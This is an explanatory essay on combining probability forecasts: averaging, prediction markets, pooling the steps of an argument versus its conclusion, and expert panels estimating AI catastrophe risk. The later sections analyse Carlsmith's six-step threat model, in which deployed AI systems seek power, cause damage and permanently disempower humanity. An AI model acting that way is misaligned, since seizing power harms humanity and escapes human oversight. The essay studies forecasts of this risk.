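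Other studies conflict on whether numerical feedback helps. Girard and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who saw others' estimates became more confident and gave more similar answers, but were less accurate overall. Critics disputed this interpretation, and a similar study that used different statistical tests found that more feedback improved group decisions.

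An organizer who can't collect reasons should at least state the baseline before sharing the first answers. If the factory forecasters know that the shared evidence supports 18%, they can recognise three reports of 40% as a sign of private evidence. Without the baseline, they will probably take the agreement as a reason to keep their forecasts unchanged. The organizer should also keep the first answers. If the second answers only move towards the middle, people have probably averaged, and it is better to pool the first answers instead, using a rule that suits the group's evidence.

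## Using a market price instead of an average

A prediction market gives people a financial reason to do better than simply averaging their probabilities. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and most people read its price as a probability, so 30 cents means 30%. A trader whose private evidence suggests the contract is underpriced can expect to profit by buying until the price reflects that evidence. A trader who has only the shared evidence has no reason to trade, because the price already reflects it. In principle, the price therefore counts shared evidence once and private evidence in full.

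### Two traders and a sponsor

In an ordinary betting market, every buyer needs a seller, and a person who suspects that the others know more may prefer not to trade at all. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, avoids both problems by having a sponsor subsidize the market. The sponsor opens with a price, and anyone can change it at any time. Whoever changes it later receives the score of their new price minus the score of the price they replaced. With a logarithmic score and a scale of $100, this comes to

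100 × ln(new price / old price) if the event happens

100 × ln((1 − new price) / (1 − old price)) if it doesn't

Suppose a sponsor opens a market on the factory at 18%, the probability that the shared evidence supports. The first forecaster has heard that orders have stopped and moves the price to 40%. The second knows about the resignations, which also have a likelihood ratio of 3. This forecaster starts from 40% and moves the price to 67%.

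| Trader | Price before | Price after | Result if the factory closes | Result if it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 40% | +$79 | −$31 |
| Second | 40% | 67% | +$51 | −$59 |
| Sponsor | | | −$130 | +$90 |

Given what the first trader knows, they can expect to make $13 by moving the price to 40%, but only about $11 by stopping at 30% or going on to 50%. Someone who has read only the newspaper article can't expect to profit from any change to the opening price, and would expect to lose about a dollar by raising it to 25%.

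We can also describe these trades as purchases of shares that each pay $1. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the price of a "yes" share as

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses, here 100. The log-odds of the price are therefore (y − n)/b, and each "yes" share that a trader buys raises them by 1/b. A trader whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of L should buy b × ln(L) shares, which is 110 shares for each of our two traders. Independent pieces of evidence add up in this market exactly as they do in Bayes' rule.

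Each payment subtracts the score that the previous trader earned, so the sponsor's total bill depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. In this example the sponsor can lose at most $170.

The second trader has to treat the price as evidence. If this trader had seen that the price matched a private estimate of 40% and done nothing, the price would have stayed at 40%, the same as an average. The second trader also has to know roughly which evidence the price already reflects. If both traders had heard only about the cancelled orders and the second had mistaken this for private news, the price would have reached 67% on evidence that supports 40%.

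Traders may also gain by hiding what they know and correcting the price later. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, describes a 2007 paper by Chen, Reeves and colleagues. They found that if the traders' evidence is independent given the outcome, no trader gains under the logarithmic rule by trading dishonestly while the others trade honestly. They also found a case of dependent evidence in which one trader does gain by trading dishonestly.

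### When the price reflects all the evidence

Ostrovsky proved that even strategic traders eventually bring the price to the value their combined evidence supports, as long as the contract is separable. A contract is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader values it at the same price v whatever they have learned, even though their combined evidence would sometimes show that v is wrong. A contract on whether two fair coins match is non-separable, because its price can stay at 50 cents forever.

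The theorem holds for a separable contract under every prior and in every equilibrium, where no trader could gain by changing strategy alone. The price of a non-separable contract stays wrong for at least one prior and equilibrium.

To see why, imagine an outsider who watches every trade. The outsider's beliefs must settle as trading nears its end. If they settle while the contract's value is still uncertain, separability means that some trader has reason to think the price is wrong and could keep making money by moving it. But that trader would already have taken the opportunity.

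A contract can also be tested directly. It passes if, for every price v, we can assign a number to each thing a trader might observe so that the traders' numbers add up to more than zero whenever the combined evidence puts the contract's value above v, and to less than zero whenever it puts the value below v. The two-coin contract fails because both matching pairs would need positive sums and both mixed pairs negative ones, but the two matching pairs together contain the same four numbers as the two mixed pairs, so their totals must be equal. The factory contract passes because the probability given all the evidence rises with the sum of the private log likelihood ratios.

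The theorem describes the price at the end of trading, but not how quickly the market reaches it. It also assumes that traders share a prior and care only about expected profit. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail to pool traders' information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike bets whose odds they don't know. The sponsor's opening price can then affect how much evidence the final price reflects, which the paper's experiment with prediction markets confirmed.

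Separability is also fragile, since a small change in what traders know can destroy it. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that this matters less if traders can buy more information while they trade. As the cost of information falls, nearly all contracts come to aggregate what traders know.

### Traders who keep their own beliefs

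Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asks what a price means if traders don't reason like Ostrovsky's. Suppose each trader has a fixed belief and a fixed budget, and wants only to maximize expected winnings. At a price of π, everyone whose belief is above π spends their whole budget on "yes" contracts, which cost π each. Everyone below π buys "no" contracts, which cost 1 − π. The market needs equal numbers of the two, so

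(share of the money on "yes") / π = (share of the money on "no") / (1 − π)

The market clears at a price π only if the share of the money on "yes" is also π. The price is therefore a quantile of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their budgets. In early October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by June 2003 cost 75 cents. On Manski's assumptions, traders with 75% of the money thought the probability was above 75%. If budgets were unrelated to beliefs, the mean belief could have been anything from 56% to 94%.

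For rare events, the gap between the price and the mean belief can be large in relative terms. Suppose traders with a tenth of the money think an event has a 12% chance of happening, and everyone else thinks it has a 1% chance. The price is then 10%, nearly five times the mean belief of 2.1%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that few people would bet everything they have on a small edge. They consider traders with logarithmic utility, a standard way of modelling aversion to risk. Such a trader, with wealth w and belief q, buys

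w(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, or sells if q is below π. Purchases and sales balance only when π equals the mean belief, weighted by wealth. In the example above, the price would be 2.1% if everyone were equally wealthy.

With other degrees of risk aversion, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the price is typically within about a percentage point of the mean belief if beliefs span ten points. They call Manski's case a worst case. They also compared market prices for American football games with probabilities from a separate competition that had about 1,300 contestants per game. The prices were close to the contestants' mean and median, though a little further from 50%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices near $0 or $1 may be less reliable, especially if traders' beliefs differ widely.

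This reply doesn't solve our problem, because a price that equals the mean belief has the same fault as any other mean. If the three factory forecasters each believe 40% and bet without learning from one another, the contract will cost 40 cents in either model, although their combined evidence supports 86%. Manski shows that the price stays the same even if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it, because each trader remains on the same side of it.

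A price can improve on the average in two ways. Traders can learn about other people's evidence from the price, as they do in Ostrovsky's model. Or, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest, accurate traders may grow richer over time, which gives their beliefs more weight. This second process takes a long series of questions and rewards general accuracy, so it doesn't give a newcomer's private evidence its full weight.

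### Laboratory markets

An experimenter who gives traders their private evidence can check how much of it the price reflects. Suppose a contract's payout depends on which of three states, A, B or C, is true, and the true state is C. Half the traders learn that it isn't A, and the other half learn that it isn't B. No trader can identify the state alone, but their combined evidence shows that it is C.

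Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of markets in which information was scattered among traders. In theory, prices should have revealed the combined information in all three. They did when traders could buy a separate contract on each state, and when a single contract was worth the same to everyone. When traders valued a single contract differently, the price reflected little of the information. A trader who sees a high price in such a market can't easily tell whether the buyers know something or just value the contract more.

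Even the successes are hard to reproduce. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that traders were very unlikely to be inferring others' information from prices under the original conditions. A model in which traders use only their own information fitted better. When the researchers combined features of the original markets in a new design, prices did aggregate the evidence reliably. They call aggregation "fragile". Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) similarly conclude from the wider laboratory literature that prices can reveal the true state when traders have only imprecise private information, but that how well this works varies.

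These results suggest that many real traders behave more like those in Manski's model than those in Ostrovsky's unless the market makes the inference easy. A sponsor who wants a probability for a yes/no event should therefore offer a contract that pays everyone the same amount and state the baseline as the opening price.

### Prices against pooled forecasts

The Good Judgment Project also ran prediction markets, with play money. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports on more than 2,400 people whom the project randomly assigned either to a market or to give probabilities, alone or in teams. The study covers 261 events over two seasons. In both seasons, the market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and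 recalibrated the result.

This comparison can't separate the effect of trading from the effect of who took part and what they saw. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) therefore had traders state their probability for the event each time they placed an order, so the market prices and the stated probabilities came from the same people. The Brier scores in the table cover 113 yes/no questions and are halved to match the modern scale.

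| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Stated probabilities, weighted and extremized | 0.105 |
| Price and stated probabilities combined | 0.105 |

The difference between the second and third rows could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but the combination was significantly more accurate than the price alone (p = 0.004). The traders' stated probabilities must therefore have contained information that their trades had not put into the price. The price was more accurate than the simple average partly because the average gave old probabilities as much weight as new ones.

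Atanasov and colleagues then looked at forecasters who had ranked in the top 2% in an earlier season. These are halved Brier scores on 136 questions from the project's last season:

| Method | Large ordinary crowd | Small elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Team forecasts, weighted and extremized | 0.102 | 0.078 |

Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy by about a fifth, even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large. The difference between markets and team forecasts was not statistically significant. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts was also more accurate than the weighted and extremized forecast of the ordinary teams. Some elite forecasters chose which system to join, and team members could exchange evidence while traders worked alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using prices instead of formulas. Still, the results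 give an organizer with a limited budget a good reason to spend it on finding accurate people before building a market.

In a randomized comparison on 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that a market with Hanson's scoring rule was more accurate than one in which traders could deal only with each other. The advantage was particularly clear on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

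More recent evidence mostly concerns calibration. Hypermind, which runs prediction markets, groups its past prices into bands five points wide and finds an average gap of about one percentage point between prices and how often the events happened. This broadly agrees with the 2026 analysis of about a million questions and contracts described earlier. But a calibrated price can still omit much private evidence, and when the price is 1%, a gap of one point is as large as the price itself.

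A harder test is whether anyone can improve on the price. Most of the AI forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown. Someone without private evidence should probably copy the price of a busy market.

### Distant and catastrophic events

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, team forecasts had their biggest advantage over market prices at the start of long questions, which lasted months. Prices on events decades away have further problems, the simplest being that a trader's money is tied up until the question resolves.

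Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of some disaster within ten years, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 5 cents. A trader can buy "no" for 95 cents and will almost certainly receive $1 in ten years. The same 95 cents would grow to $1.41 in a bond that pays 4% a year. At that interest rate and a 1% chance of disaster, buying "no" beats the bond only if the contract's price is above about 5 cents for a one-year contract, 19 cents for a five-year contract and 33 cents for a ten-year contract. Below those levels, a few enthusiasts can hold the price far above what the evidence supports. Interest also discourages people from buying "yes", so the price can be too low as well. A platform can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the money it holds.

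Interest can't correct the price of a contract on human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A "yes" contract is worthless to its owner, and a "no" contract pays whenever its owner is alive. The "yes" price should therefore be close to zero whether traders believe the probability of extinction is 1% or 90%.

Two people can get round this by having the sceptic pay first. For example, the sceptic gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years if humanity survives. With interest at 4%, the pessimist gains on average if the chance of extinction is above 26%. But the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay, and the pessimist has to want the money now, so the terms will reflect credit risk and impatience as well as the probability of extinction.

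Traders can survive a lesser catastrophe and collect their winnings, but the catastrophe changes how much money is worth to them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market. That assumption fails for a homeowner who buys a contract that pays out after a flood. The contract works as insurance, so the homeowner may knowingly pay 3 cents for a 1% chance of receiving a dollar.

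Trading on rare events is also likely to be thin because traders gain so little from research. In the factory market, the first trader could expect to earn $13 by moving the price from 18% to 40%. If the same sponsor opened a market on a catastrophe at 2%, a trader who found evidence that the true probability was 1% could expect to earn only 31 cents. The sponsor would need to multiply the subsidy by about 40 to offer the same reward, and keep the market open for decades.

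Contracts on nearer events, such as whether a particular warning sign will appear by the end of next year, avoid most of these problems. But the market price doesn't show how much the warning sign would change the probability of the catastrophe, so someone has to judge that separately.

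## Pooling the steps of an argument or only its conclusion

To estimate how likely it is that a warning sign will appear and a catastrophe will follow, a forecaster can multiply the probability of the sign by the probability of a catastrophe after it. Many estimates of AI risk work this way, some with as many as six steps, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true.

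A group can pool such estimates in two ways, which can give very different results. Each person can multiply their own probabilities, and the group then pools the products. Or the group can pool the probabilities for each step and then multiply the pooled figures.

### Two forecasters who both say 9%

Suppose a new drug will go on sale only if it passes its trial and the regulator then approves it. A doctor gives the trial a 90% chance of success and, if it succeeds, gives approval a 10% chance. A former regulator puts those chances at 10% and 90%. Both conclude that the drug has a 9% chance of going on sale.

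| | Trial succeeds | Approval after success | Drug goes on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the conclusions | | | 9% |
| Pool the steps, then multiply | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Each is well informed only on the step they rate high | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Each is well informed only on the step they rate low | 10% | 10% | 1% |

If the doctor helped to run the trial, the regulator knows the agency, and each only guessed at the other step, the probability of the conclusion should be 81%. If instead each was well informed on the step they gave a low figure and guessed at the other, it should be 1%. If either one is well informed on both steps and the other on neither, it should be 9%. The 25% is right only if the two are equally likely to be the informed one on each step, and who is right about the trial is independent of who is right about approval.

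Pooling by step therefore helps when different members know about different steps and the group can identify who knows about which. If it can't, and so weights everyone equally on each step, it is still guessing about its members, though not in the same way as when it pools only their conclusions.

For two steps, the gap between the methods has a simple formula:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

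The covariance is positive if the same people tend to rate both steps high, and negative if people who rate one step high tend to rate the other low. In the drug example it is −0.16, which lowers 25% to 9%. If one person had instead given both steps 90% and the other had given both 10%, their conclusions would have been 81% and 1%, which average 41%, while pooling the steps would still have given 25%.

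### Premise-based pooling

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call pooling the steps of an argument the premise-based approach. The group chooses some basic claims as premises and pools people's probabilities for each one separately. The pooled probabilities constrain the probabilities of all other claims but don't always determine them. For example, a group that has pooled its probabilities for rain and for heat still has to judge how strongly the two are correlated before it can give the probability of both occurring.

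One argument for the approach is that people often reason from the steps to the conclusion themselves. If someone's view of the trial shapes their view of the drug's prospects, and not the other way round, we learn nothing more about the trial from their figure for the drug.

In return, the group gives up eventwise independence for conclusions, since the pooled probability of a conclusion no longer depends only on the probabilities that people give it. The pooled probability may even differ from one that every member shares. Suppose one person is certain that the trial will fail but that a successful drug would be approved, and the other is certain that the trial will succeed but that the drug would not be approved. Both give the drug no chance of approval, but averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each step, and multiplying these gives the drug a 25% chance. Dietrich and List point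 out that agreement on a conclusion can be spurious, because people may not agree on any of the reasons for it.

The weights are more of a problem. Dietrich and List prove that if the premises have certain logical connections, and the group must preserve certain kinds of agreement, it has to pool every premise linearly and keep each member's weight the same across premises. It then can't give the doctor more weight on trials and the regulator more weight on approvals.

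A version of their climate example shows what goes wrong otherwise. The three claims are that carbon dioxide is above some threshold, that exceeding this threshold makes Arctic summers ice-free, and that Arctic summers are ice-free. An emissions expert is certain of the first claim and rejects the other two, while an ice expert is certain of the second and rejects the others. If the group believes each expert on their own subject, it accepts the first two claims, which together imply the third. But it also rejects the third, as both experts do, so it contradicts itself.

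A chain of conditional probabilities avoids this contradiction. The probability that the trial succeeds and the probability of approval after a success can each take any value, so a group can weight its members differently at each step. But the group must then accept whatever conclusion follows, even if no member believes it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applies this kind of chain to the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. Nine reviewers later gave their own probabilities for all six steps, as did a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, recruited by Good Judgment.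 Carlsmith reports the superforecasters' 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range of nine reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25–90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
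| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–90% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.00002–44% | 0.2% |

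An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable". Low and high figures for the steps gave results of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps in the report. Changing one step could have been enough. Raising the fifth from 40% to 80% gives 10%, and he had already said he was considering a higher figure for that step.

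Comparing estimates for each step shows where people disagree, which can't be seen from the totals. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on each of the first three steps and much less worried on each of the last three. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth step, which he considers largely a question of ethics. Combining the superforecasters' figures for the first five steps with Carlsmith's for the sixth gives 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

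A reader can also update a single step. Raising the first step to 95%, for example, would raise Carlsmith's original total from 5% to 7.5%. But the later steps may have to change too, since faster progress leaves less time to make the systems safe.

### The reviewers' figures, pooled both ways

For these reviewers, the order of pooling and multiplying matters about as much as the choice of mean.

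| | Pool the steps, then multiply | Pool the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine reviewers, arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Nine reviewers, median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.2% | 1% |

(The reviewers' conclusions here are the products of their own steps. The superforecasters' 1% is the median of the overall probabilities they gave.)

With the arithmetic mean, pooling the conclusions gives twice the probability that pooling the steps does. Reviewers who rated one step high tended to rate others high, so a few of them reached overall probabilities of 30% or more, and these dominate the average. With the median, pooling the conclusions gives the lower result. Most reviewers had serious doubts about at least one step, but not always the same one. The median for each step therefore leaves out many of those doubts, but they still lower the reviewers' own conclusions and so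 the median conclusion.

Which order is better depends on how expertise is spread across the panel. If the optimists and pessimists disagree because one side understands AI better overall, pooling the conclusions keeps each person's view intact. If an economist knows most about incentives and an engineer about the difficulty of alignment, the panel should pool by step and give each of them more weight on the step they know best. The ranges in the first table don't show which case applies.

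### A mean of 10% and a typical result below 2%

Froolow's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI risk* uses Carlsmith's steps to estimate how uncertain the overall probability is. Froolow randomly drew one person's answer for each step from a collection, multiplied the answers, and repeated this many times. Each product is a synthetic forecast that may combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment.

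The arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts was 9.65%, but the geometric mean of their odds gave 1.6%, which Froolow used as the headline figure. About a third of the forecasts were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%.

The drug example shows how such a gap arises. Drawing one of the two answers at random for each step gives four equally likely results: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, their median is 9%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 12.5%. A product is large only when every factor is large, so most results are small and a few large ones raise the mean. The gap usually widens with more steps.

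Readers disputed the headline figure. One described a game in which we think our chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. We can take a bet that pays $80 if we win and costs $20 if we lose. Our overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and we should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance, which would lead us to refuse the bet.

This objection is correct if the simulated results represent levels of risk that the world might have. A person who is unsure which world they live in should average the probabilities over the possible worlds. Froolow replied that there were reasonable grounds for using the geometric mean to pool forecasts. That is true when people have read the same evidence differently, but the synthetic forecasts are not anyone's opinions. A proposal from the same exchange separates the two tasks by pooling people's answers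 to each step geometrically and then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty.

Drawing each step's answer independently also removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic at every step, so the mean of the simulated products is the product of the average answers. For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, this would be the 5.6% in the table, half the average of their own conclusions.

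Froolow considered the spread more important than the choice of mean. If many possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, finding out which kind we live in could be valuable. But we can describe any risk as a spread, such as a 10% risk as an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk. This changes what we should do only if we can learn which risk we face, or if our actions affect one more than the other.

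### Why the product may be too low

The main objection to such estimates is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes three mistakes it covers: people don't update enough on the earlier steps, leave out other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The first mistake amounts to treating the steps as independent. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. If they are competent, each of six steps towards disaster has a 30% chance of happening, and if they are incompetent, each has a 90% chance. Each step on its own then has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 5%. The correct answer is 27%, because once the first few steps have happened, we can be nearly sure that governments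 and companies are incompetent. After five steps, the sixth has a 90% chance.

Nate Soares makes a similar point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and also worries that the number of steps influences the final estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step something like 50%, which comes to 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the format produced much of it.

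Soares tested this on himself. His figures for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six-step version gave about 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was trying to avoid the error. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave the steps probabilities that multiply to 44%, but put the overall risk at 65%.

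The same habit can make an estimate too high. In an example from Harms, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels modest for any one year. This implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century. Whichever outcome depends on every step turning out a certain way will tend to look unlikely.

A chain also counts only the disasters that pass through all its steps. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since a company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also excludes harm from people misusing AI that does what they want. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose five-stage estimate Harms criticizes, got 2.6% from the chain and put misuse separately at 8%, about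 three times as high.

### One framework, many forecasters

If a list of steps leaves out some routes to disaster, everyone who fills it in shares the error, and adding forecasters won't remove it. Carlsmith's reviewers, the superforecasters and Froolow all used Carlsmith's list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes its own claims about misalignment and power-seeking, but includes a table matching them to Carlsmith's premises and describes the two sets as closely related. The list may be a good one, but agreement among estimates built on it is weak evidence that it covers the important routes. The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's arguments for his numbers, so their figures for the steps aren't independent of his.

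### Replies to the charge of bias

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however many there are, so any error must be in the probabilities or in what the chain leaves out. Some claims do require many things to happen. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judged this prediction as a whole might well overestimate its probability. So although splitting an argument into steps can exaggerate how much it requires, compressing it can hide some of those requirements.

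Carlsmith therefore thinks the task is to divide an argument into naturally distinct steps. If one underlying factor, such as how competently governments respond, drives several steps, it should be its own step. He argues that three steps are close to the minimum here, because AI must arrive, alignment must be hard and people must fail to cope. He also doubts that most of the risk lies outside his six steps, since nearly every scenario in which AI takes power includes the last three.

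Carlsmith's report checks the total with a three-step version of the argument, and its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. This is weak support, because he had made his probabilities consistent with each other and was used to thinking in six steps. He also restated the argument in terms of survival, which came to 95%. Soares replied that this version has the same structure, since humanity survives if any one step fails. A fairer test would list what survival requires. With illustrative probabilities of 50% for having at least 20 years to prepare, 75% for alignment being easy and 60% for a competent research culture, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions weren't met, so this version also leaves out possible routes to its outcome.

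The superforecasters' survey included a direct question about whether people's multiplied figures differed from the probability they would have given without the steps. The pooled answers, 0.2% and 1%, don't by themselves show bias, because medians can differ this much even if every individual is consistent. Testing for bias requires comparing each person's own two figures, as with Kokotajlo.

A panel can make that comparison easy by asking members for the overall probability before showing them the steps. Members then give a probability for each step, say which steps they know most about, and list any other ways the conclusion could be true. If a member's overall probability differs from the one their steps imply, the organizer can ask whether they forgot to update on an earlier step, had another route to the conclusion in mind, or hadn't noticed how much the conclusion requires.

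## Reading a pooled figure for AI risk

Most people see only a single published number for AI risk, without the steps or individual forecasts behind it. Two large panels published such numbers in 2026, and they differ by a factor of more than 20. Much of that gap arises because the panels were asked different questions.

### Two panels from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys several hundred experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. These are the median expert's answers:

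| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

These figures are medians, so they don't depend on exactly how worried the most worried experts are. Each figure also assumes a particular scenario. The 10% figure assumes rapid progress, so "experts put the risk at 10%" is a misquotation if it leaves out that condition.

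To get a figure without that condition, we need each scenario's probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 4% and 8%.

This calculation is less reliable than it looks, partly because it multiplies the pooled probabilities of each step, which can give a different result from pooling each expert's own product. The 23% also may not be a probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone certain that 23% of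 the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will.

The 277 experts on the panel who responded in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. They disagree a good deal, and a median shows neither that disagreement nor each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounts for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

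The second panel used a different pooling rule and a much lower threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds they saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own ratings. The published figure for each risk is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities its raters gave to the catastrophic level.

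The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming that companies and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. With "pragmatic" precautions, it fell to 12%.

LEAP's median for 2030 was only 1% even with rapid progress, but its threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the other panel's figures. LEAP's experts still seem somewhat less worried, since 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

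The mean of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure how much the experts disagree or how uncertain the risk is.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how strongly the separate risks are correlated. Eighteen of them had a probability of at least 10% without new precautions. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some overlap by definition, since a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

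### The 2022 tournament

Two older figures for the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

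The tournament's organizers couldn't pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. It also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

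Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for the meta-predictions described earlier. This encourages them to think hard about shared evidence, but they can't use private evidence to predict the forecasts of people who haven't seen it. The prizes for persuasion gave forecasters with private evidence a reason to disclose it.

These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
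|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. The figures in the experts' column come from only about 30 people, because most of the 89 experts specialized in something other than AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, and that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk from all sources. Those participants may have had better judgment, but most participants gave low figures, so people with typical views would have found the others easier to predict.

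Participants had practical explanations for the lack of agreement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He also found that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype and didn't look closely enough to see why he disagreed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

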